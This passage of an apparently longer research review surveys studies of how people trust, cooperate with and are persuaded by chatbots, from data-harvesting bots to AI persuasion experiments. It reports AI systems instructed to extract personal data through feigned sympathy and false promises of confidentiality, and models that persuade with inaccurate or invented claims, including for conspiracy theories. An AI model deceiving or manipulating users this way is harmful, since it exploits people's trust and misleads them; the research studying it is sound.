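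An ordinary chatbot served as the baseline. A "direct" chatbot asked for personal data in every reply. A "user-benefit" chatbot answered the user's request before asking. A "reciprocal" chatbot did the same and also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, and assured users that it would not judge them and would keep what they said confidential. The researchers used another language model to count the items of personal information in each conversation, and checked a sample by hand.

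| Chatbot | Personal data obtained | Conversations with signs of discomfort | Confirmed cases of false data (40 in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Least, usually close to none | not reported | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | 33.6% | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | More than ordinary, less than the other two | none | 4 |

The paper's abstract describes the social strategy as the most effective, but the reciprocal chatbots obtained significantly less information than the other two malicious kinds. Their advantage was that people hardly noticed the attempt to get information from them. Users rated them the least risky of the malicious chatbots, trusted them as much as the ordinary ones, and found their questions just as relevant and justified. One participant said it was like chatting with a friend on a messaging app, while another,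 who had talked to a direct chatbot, felt "like I was being interrogated".

Participants were also more honest with the reciprocal chatbots. Many people gave the direct and user-benefit chatbots false or vague answers, such as an invented name or "a small city". Zhan and colleagues were able to check some answers from 61 people against what they had already told the recruitment site, and 57 of them had accurately reported whether they gave false data. The direct chatbots' lead is therefore probably smaller when only true information counts, though the researchers did not calculate by how much.

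Reciprocity may not be why the reciprocal chatbots seemed harmless. Their instructions also included warmth and a promise of confidentiality, among other things. A few users found the stories about other people artificial, but nobody objected to the supportive manner. The reciprocal chatbots' questions also fitted the conversation better. When one user asked a user-benefit chatbot for advice on changing jobs, it asked for his name and age, though he had expected questions about his skills.

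The user-benefit chatbot is arguably the purer test of reciprocity, because it does the user a favour and then asks for something, much as Regan's assistant did. It obtained no more than the direct chatbot. But more than half of the direct chatbots also answered users' requests first, without being told to, so the two differed little.

How much data a chatbot collected depended mostly on whether it asked. The three malicious kinds asked about equally often, while the ordinary chatbot rarely did. The smaller Mistral model tended to stop asking after two or three exchanges and collected the least. The largest model, a version of Meta's Llama 3, often asked several questions at once and collected the most. Users felt that it asked for too much but did not consider it riskier.

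People may also answer more readily in a conversation than elsewhere. In a separate test, a form offered people a more personalised chat in exchange for their data, and 24% gave any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot. The comparison is imperfect because people saw the form before they had enjoyed any conversation, and could easily skip it.

Participants mostly revealed fairly ordinary details, such as their age, hobbies and country, though some mentioned their health or income. They were also in a paid university study, which probably made them less wary than they would be with an unknown website.

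### Taking advantage of generous machines

When returning a favour costs money, people treat machines much worse than they treat other people. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had American participants play games with either an anonymous person or an AI, for points worth two cents each. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player gets nothing. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same position, and the researchers told participants that it was being developed to reason much as people do.

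| Decision | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: first player trusts | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game: second player returns the trust | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken (worst for both if neither gives way) | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt (betraying a cooperative partner costs points) | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity game: final decision to share | 43% | 22% |

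People took advantage of the AI even though they didn't expect it to be selfish. In the Trust game, 83% of second players predicted that the AI would trust them, compared with 79% who predicted that a person would. They also weren't simply trying to beat the AI, since in the Stag Hunt they could have finished ahead of it by accepting fewer points, and very few did. The difference in the Stag Hunt was not statistically significant.

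The Reciprocity game is the clearest test because the second player takes a risk with nothing to gain for herself. After this act of kindness, the first player decides whether to share the winnings equally or take everything. Only 11 of 51 people shared with a kind AI, compared with 21 of 49 with a kind person. People who took everything also felt much less guilty when the other player was an AI. Further versions of the Trust game gave similar results, including one in which the AI earned money for the institution it represented.

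Earlier work found similar results. *The art of compensation*, a study of mixed teams, cites a review of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to behave more selfishly towards computer players. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall and colleagues (2018) got people to cooperate with an algorithm about as much as people cooperate with one another. The algorithm sent signals to its partner and played the same partner repeatedly. But Karpus and colleagues note that this worked only while people thought they were playing a human, and that in a later experiment cooperation collapsed once people knew they were playing a machine.

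The tendency to exploit machines varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with earlier American data. In Japan, 56% of second players returned an AI's trust and 66% returned a person's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rates for AI and human partners were almost identical. Japanese participants who exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among the Americans. People in Japan may still have a modest tendency to exploit machines, but it is clearly weaker than in the United States.

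The games in both of these studies allowed no conversation. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a new partner, and could exchange messages before each round. They knew from the start whether their partners were people or machines. The machines were language models with one of three personas: selfish, always cooperative, or "fair", which meant weighing the common good but slightly favouring their own interest.

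People cooperated with the fair machines about as much as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the machines that always cooperated, even though they rated those machines more trustworthy and likeable than people and rated their messages higher in quality. In all conditions, players often broke promises to cooperate, and people did so more often with machines of any kind than with each other.

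The fair machines sometimes broke promises too. Wang and colleagues suggest that this helped to establish cooperation as a norm, since participants with fair partners also expected other participants to cooperate. This is plausible and resembles the advantage that tit for tat has over unconditional generosity. But partners changed every round, so nobody could punish a particular machine or be punished by it, and the personas differed in more than their reliability. The experiment shows that conversation can lead people to cooperate with an openly labelled machine as much as they do with humans, which older machines had failed to achieve. It also shows that liking a machine isn't enough to make people treat it well.

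The first row of the table of games matters more than the second to someone who wants to exploit users through a chatbot. People trusted an AI with their own money about as often as they trusted a person. A swindler needs users' trust much more than their gratitude, and building trust slowly is a large part of many frauds.

### Arguing less with a machine

People can also be more vulnerable to machines when they don't extend a human habit to them. In *From People to Prompts*, the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino (2026) describes studies he did with S. Jung, in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot, and others believed they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of each person's initial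 view.

People argued back less and changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to an AI. The same model wrote the replies in both conditions, so better arguments from the AI can't explain the difference. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones built in. When people disagree with another person, they argue back partly in the hope of changing that person's mind. If they see no chance of that, they may not bother, and so may never think of the objections that would have protected their own view.

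The belief is often wrong, since many chatbots give way to their users too readily. The result could also have another explanation, because some people think machines are more objective than humans. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports related work by the researchers Lu and Tormala, who found that people were more open to opposing political views when they thought an AI had written them. Lu hopes this could help reduce polarisation, but Tormala warns that it could also help misinformation spread, because the openness doesn't depend on whether the message is accurate. It is also easy to change one's mind about when people exercise, and people may argue harder with a chatbot about something that matters to them.

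### Which social rules transfer?

Whether people apply a social rule to a machine seems to depend mostly on how much they have to give up and on whether they think the machine can be hurt or persuaded. Fogg and Nass's participants did about 44 extra seconds of work for a computer that had helped them, and answering a friendly question takes even less effort. In the Trust game, returning an AI's favour meant giving up 30 points, or 60 cents. Most Americans kept the money and felt little guilt, presumably because they thought nobody would suffer. Arguing with a machine seems worthwhile only if it might change its mind.

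This explanation is tentative. The experiments are decades apart and differ in much besides the size of the repayment, including whether the machine could talk, and none varied that size while keeping everything else the same. Even a small repayment may also be worth a lot to the operator. A user who wouldn't give a machine 60 cents may tell it her age, job and home town without thinking of this as returning a favour, especially if its replies have been kind.

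## Does fluent writing make a claim seem true?

People believe fluent statements slightly more readily than awkward ones. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with short trivia statements. It is harder to say how much of people's trust in a chatbot comes from fluency, because chatbot answers are usually also long, detailed and confident.

### What makes a statement easy to take in

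Reber and Unkelbach trace fluency to repetition, familiar structure and features of the statement itself. People identify a word sooner as it slowly emerges from visual noise if they have read it before, and this seems to depend little on whether they remember reading it. Familiar structure has a similar effect. After people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, they read new strings faster if these follow the same rules. A sentence could therefore feel easy to read because it resembles others, although Reber and Unkelbach knew of little evidence on whether resemblance alone makes a claim seem truer.

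Clear print, regular spelling, rhyme and coherence with the surrounding text make a statement easier to take in. A word is also easier to take in when the reader expects it. For example, "trail" is easier at the end of "The hikers got lost when they lost the trail" than at the end of "He helped the company build a new trail".

People notice when a text is easy to read but are poor at telling why. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) describes an experiment in which people read instructions for an exercise routine. When the font was hard to read, they expected the exercise itself to be hard.

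Schwarz also explains why ease can influence so many judgements. To decide whether a claim is true, a person can ask whether it fits what she knows, is consistent, has supporting evidence, is believed by others and comes from a credible source. Answering these questions takes effort, and people can use ease as a quick, rough answer to all of them. For example, a claim that contradicts itself is usually harder to follow, and one that many people repeat becomes easier to follow. But a clear font produces the same feeling of ease, even though it has no bearing on any of the five questions.

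### Repetition, print and rhyme

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked students how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. The statements covered politics, sport and the arts, and few of the students would have known the answers. There were three sessions, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared in all three. Over time, the students grew more confident that these repeated statements were true, including the false ones, while their ratings of the other statements did not change. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

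Repetition does not isolate the effect of fluency, because a person may also remember hearing a claim before and count that as independent evidence for it. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 1992 experiment by Begg and colleagues that makes this explanation less likely. Participants heard some statements in a man's voice and others in a woman's, and learned that everything one of the voices said was false. Later they still judged that voice's statements true more often than new ones, although anyone who remembered which voice had made a statement would have rejected it.

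Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested fluency without repetition. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true at about chance level and the easier ones true more often than that. The colour of the letters has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so the difference is direct evidence of a fluency effect.

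In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) changed the wording instead of the colour. According to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, they collected 30 rhyming sayings unfamiliar to their participants and replaced the last word of each with a synonym that did not rhyme. In "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", for example, "reveals" became "unmasks". People judged the rhyming versions to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour, but the advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned them to separate a saying's poetry from its meaning. This is good evidence that wording matters, but it isolates fluency less well than the colour experiment, because synonyms differ slightly in meaning and a rhyme may make a saying sound like old folk wisdom.

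### How strong is the effect?

A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues combined 70 studies and found that repetition raised judged truth by about 0.49 standard deviations. The effect of colour in Reber and Schwarz's experiment was only 0.13. Roughly, someone who would otherwise accept 50 statements in 100 would accept about 69 with the larger effect and about 55 with the smaller one. Repetition may have a larger effect partly because it also gives people something to remember. The smaller figure is a better guide to the effect of easy reading alone.

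An ecological account also needs true statements to be easier to take in, or people would have no reason to learn the link. Five experiments with a total of 712 participants partly supported this. People found statements and sums they knew to be true easier to read than ones they knew to be false, and true sums were also easier to listen to. But when people didn't know whether a statement was true, its truth made no difference to how legible it seemed. Statements therefore seemed easier to read when they matched what people already believed. That makes ease of reading a poor way to judge a chatbot's answers, since people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

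The setting matters too, as Unkelbach's colour-contrast training suggested. In *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020) briefly showed 49 people 20 statements, then asked whether each of these and 20 new ones had been used as fake news on social media. Participants said yes to 52% of the repeated statements and 42% of the new ones, and were no better than chance at telling true from false. A larger experiment gave the same result. When the question did not mention social media, repetition made statements seem truer, as usual. Readers who came to associate smooth prose with unreliable machines might likewise start to treat it as a sign that a claim is false, but these experiments did not test that.

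### When a machine writes every sentence well

The classic experiments compare easy statements with hard ones, but nearly everything a chatbot writes is easy to read, which could weaken the effect. Schwarz points out that people respond more to changes in fluency than to a constant level of it, so experiments find larger effects when each participant sees both easy and hard statements.

The effect of fluency also seems to depend on how surprising it is. In one experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, people who had studied a list were especially likely to falsely recognise new items such as HENSION, a non-word that is surprisingly easy to read. Other researchers found that fluency raised judged truth most when a fluent statement followed several less fluent ones. Chatbot prose may therefore impress someone who has just read a badly written forum post more than someone who reads it all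 day and may have stopped noticing how smooth it is.

Fluency can't help readers spot mistakes, even if it no longer impresses them. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The researchers had invented some of the content, such as a Chinese "Hua Dynasty" that developed silk, and matched the fabrications to the true summaries in length, tone and scholarly style. Without any label or other signal, the fabrications averaged 6.28 and the true summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. One participant judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

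The result is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues call a fluency trap, but every summary was fluent, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have believed an awkward version less. Participants may have known too little about the subjects to tell which summaries were false. Differences in topic may also have affected the comparison, since without a signal, the fabricated summaries were about silk or matcha and the true one was about quantum computing.

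A clean test would compare smooth and awkward wordings of the same claims, matched for length, information and expressed confidence. Some recent studies come fairly close. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), language models rewrote scientific texts in a long chain, each starting from the previous version, and readers rated the final versions 0.5 to 1.0 points more credible on a seven-point scale. But the rewriting also turned cautious wording into confident wording, so ease of reading may have had little to do with the increase. The increase also came with no matching change in what readers said they would do.

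*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) asked people to edit research abstracts and rate how readable they were. People were more confident in their edits when AI had written the original, and most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for perceived readability. This fits a fluency effect, but the result concerns people's confidence in their own edits rather than their belief in a claim. Each person also gave both ratings, so someone who felt the editing went well may have rated both readability and confidence highly.

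The study that came closest to varying only ease of processing used video. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) compared a normal video with a less clear one, which people found harder to process. Average credibility was 6.2 out of 7 for the normal video and 5.8 for the unclear one. However, 74% of those who saw the unclear version thought somebody had digitally altered it, compared with 14% of those who saw the normal one. They may have trusted it less because they suspected tampering, which would be a sensible inference, rather than because it was harder to process.

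### Polished prose is not always easy prose

Readers sometimes take difficulty as a sign of quality. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied about 2.1 million research papers posted online before peer review. They measured complexity by reversing a standard reading-ease score, which is based on the length of sentences and words. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they did, even though papers with such signs were more complex on average.

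The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Elaborate prose stopped being a sign of good work once it became easy to produce, much as tailored job applications did in Galdin and Silbert's study. But the reviewers do not seem to have been easy to fool, since they gave the elaborate AI-assisted papers lower scores. The evidence is observational, and the researchers inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts.

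*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analysed 69,209 health informatics articles and concluded that AI assistance is not simply a sign of weaker scholarship. This is compatible with the reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found, which concerns differences between more and less complex papers within the AI-assisted group.

### Explanations for wrong answers

Chatbots usually explain their answers, which ought to help users notice mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, and the researchers varied whether it gave an explanation and links to sources.

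| What came with the answer | Agreed with Theta when it was right | Agreed with Theta when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones in the first row because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by less than 5. Overall, they raised the share of questions that participants got right from 44.5% to 47.7%, but they made things worse for users when the chatbot was wrong. Sources were more useful, since they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

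Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Contradictions make a text less fluent, but they were also a good reason to reject these answers, so the lower agreement does not show that people were judging by how easy the text was to process. The contradictions also arose by chance in particular questions, which may have differed in other ways. It is more striking that most people still accepted answers with self-contradictory explanations.

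In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants could seldom solve the problems themselves. Each problem came with an AI's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Each person saw one of five formats, with 25 people per format. A reasoning trace is the working that some models write out before they answer.

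| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their numbers support this only weakly. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, and a reasoning trace left it unchanged. The 4-point gap could easily be due to chance, since there were only about 100 judgements of wrong answers per format. On their measure of false trust, shown in the last column of the table, people did worst with no explanation.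 They did best with the two-sided format, but its lead is also small for a study of this size.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a smaller, earlier study, found that when people checked claims with AI help and reached the wrong verdict, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These studies show that explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers, but they don't show that fluency is the cause, because the explanations in all of them also add length, information and reasons.

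### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) come closer to separating these factors in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by varying length and expressed certainty independently. They had 179 people read answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate the chance that each was right. The answers came from older models by OpenAI and Google. Some had a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and others a short one (24 to 34 words). The briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", about nine words in all.

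Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a measure of how often a person rated a right answer higher than a wrong one, where guessing would score 50%, people scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. In a related experiment, the probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers scored 75% to 78%, while people reading the ordinary explanations scored about 59% to 60%.

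Explanations of every length appeared with every level of certainty, so confident tone can't explain the effect of length. Fluency also seems an unlikely explanation, since a hundred words take more effort to read than nine. People seem more likely to have taken a long explanation as a sign that the model knew the subject, or to have judged it by how many reasons it gave.

More reasons are useful only to someone who can judge them, and most participants lacked the expertise to do so. One question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The model correctly answered "velocity" but gave a wrong explanation, saying "I am sure" and claiming that velocity "is conserved in collisions". Momentum is conserved, and the carts share a velocity because they are stuck together.

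## Do many facts persuade even when some are false?

A long explanation may convince people because it seems to contain many reasons. This shortcut is sensible when the explanation comes from a person. Someone who can quickly list a dozen specific facts about rail fares has usually studied the subject, and facts are normally easier to find for a strong case than for a weak one. Inventing facts is risky because a knowledgeable listener may notice. A language model can produce dozens of specific claims within seconds on either side of almost any question, so the number of claims is much weaker evidence that its case is good.

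### Nine arguments or three

*Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) suggests how people might acquire this shortcut. They may learn to treat length as a sign of strength if the strong messages they have encountered were usually longer and more detailed than the weak ones. The paper cites a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which people who seemed to be following simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

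Petty and Cacioppo varied both the number and the quality of the arguments. Students with little personal stake in the proposal found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when all were poor. Students the proposal would affect cared more about whether the arguments were good.

The two psychologists built this result into a general theory in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). In their theory, people weigh arguments carefully when they have both the motivation and the ability, and otherwise rely on cues such as the number of arguments and the attractiveness of the speaker. A person who badly wants to get the answer right may still have to rely on cues if she doesn't know the subject. The theory also predicts that opinion changes based on cues will fade sooner than those based on careful thought.

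The number of arguments can also matter to people who are thinking hard. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people a message with either two or six arguments. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after reading six, and the writer's likeability made no difference to them. Six arguments usually contain more reasons than two, so being persuaded more by six isn't necessarily a mistake.

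### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by chatbots. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A model's effect is the difference in final agreement, in points, between the people it talked to and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

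Talking to a model changed opinions more than reading a 200-word message it had written (about 9 points versus about 6 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model). The researchers then varied how they chose, trained and instructed the models.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 |
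| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a small open model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

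Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given how much people worry about political messages tailored to the individual. Some models received a person's initial opinion and reasons, and others also received the person's age, gender and political leanings. No method of using this information added more than 1 point.

The researchers randomly assigned eight instructions, including one to use facts and evidence. That instruction produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out her views before arguing, were less effective than this general instruction.

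To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each of more than 91,000 conversations (its claim density). The counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Instructions that led to more claims also tended to produce larger effects, with each extra claim associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that the experimental conditions produced overall, and for 75% among commercial models.

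The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so this doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. A model that focuses on evidence may also sound more confident or stay closer to the subject.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the same instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall benefit. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for its side by 20 percentage points with the instruction and 17 without. OpenAI's GPT-5 raised it by 11 points with the instruction and 20 without. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers weren't associated with larger changes of opinion either.

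This is the best evidence against a simple rule that more facts persuade more, but it isn't a direct test, because Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the prominence of sources and numbers from 1 to 5 instead of counting claims. The strategy most strongly associated with persuasion was suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, but a chatbot may do that mainly when the listener already seems convinced.

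### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search check 466,769 claims from the 19-model study, and it rated 81% as more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The newer version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Training on persuasive conversations improved accuracy by about 5 points but had no detectable effect on persuasion.

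The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with a study-wide average of 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear about seven false claims instead of one, but also about sixteen true ones instead of five.

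The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, or they may have helped to persuade. To find out, the researchers told one model to use made-up information, which did not make it more persuasive. However, the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was unlikely to detect a benefit from lying. They also found that, among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive.

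AI messages may contain more claims as models improve. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion instructions with a newer model and found 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 study. The newer model is the most likely reason, although the two studies did not compare models under identical conditions.

### AI against champion debaters

If the number of claims matters so much, AI should have an advantage over even very good human persuaders, because it can write claims faster than they can type them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The persuaders' 6,923 conversation partners did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI was one of several leading commercial models, instructed to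 persuade by giving information.

The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. The researchers tried hard to find and motivate good opponents. One group had come through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters could also earn a bonus for each conversation.

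| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. In the first two experiments, the most persuasive human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI's.

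Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

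### Slowing the AI down

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that had to roughly match the debaters' reply length and response time. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points. Its claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12.

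Slowing the AI down also lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. This suggests that the limits mainly reduced the information people received, though they also made the conversation less pleasant.

The researchers studied 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average persuasive effects. The researchers measured the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 claims to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The number of accurate claims accounted for less of the variation, 75%. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The number of claims also predicted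 persuasion better than word count did.

These figures are averages for 13 groups and are much less informative about any one conversation. The groups also differed in skill, practice and pay. The slowed-down AI fits the pattern imperfectly. The debaters' 54% increase implies that they made between four and five claims per conversation after coaching, yet they persuaded people as well as an AI making 12. They may have chosen better claims or done something else well that counting claims doesn't measure.

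The simplest alternative explanation is that human persuaders chose the wrong approach. They said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI's lead over them was 6 points.

Participants seldom noticed false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Few of them probably knew much about all the policies they discussed, and they had little time to look things up during a 14-minute chat. Smooth writing may also have made the errors harder to notice.

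### Donations and later opinions

People can state an opinion in a survey without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used real money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 fundraisers from a British company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. A fundraiser or an AI talked to participants, who could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

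Compared with a conversation about something else, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give and got more from those who gave. It is less clear that facts were the reason. People rated the AI higher than the fundraisers on all seven persuasion methods the researchers asked about, and its largest lead was in helping people form a definite plan to give. The fundraisers also had to type, although they were used to talking to people.

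When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's conversation nor the fundraisers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Most of the effect on opinions had also disappeared when 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Shift immediately afterwards | Shift 5–10 months later |
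|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (could be chance) |

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that the effect declines steeply over the first year. A small lasting effect may still matter in a close election, particularly if people have such conversations often. Nobody in these studies received a reminder.

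The decline doesn't show that listeners had relied on a cue. If the AI succeeded because listeners counted claims, Petty and Cacioppo's theory would predict that its effect would fade faster than the human persuaders' effect. Instead, the AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5%. Both remaining effects are so small and uncertain that this is only weak evidence against the prediction.

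### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Political opinions are seldom simply true or false, so these experiments can't show whether a model is as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. People who gave ratings outside that range were excluded. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. Fact-checks classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

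In most of the experiments, the models were allowed to invent evidence. In one, the standard GPT-4o was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The researchers checked the claims with a web-search model and counted a claim as false if its accuracy score was below 40 out of 100.

| Model | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
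|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
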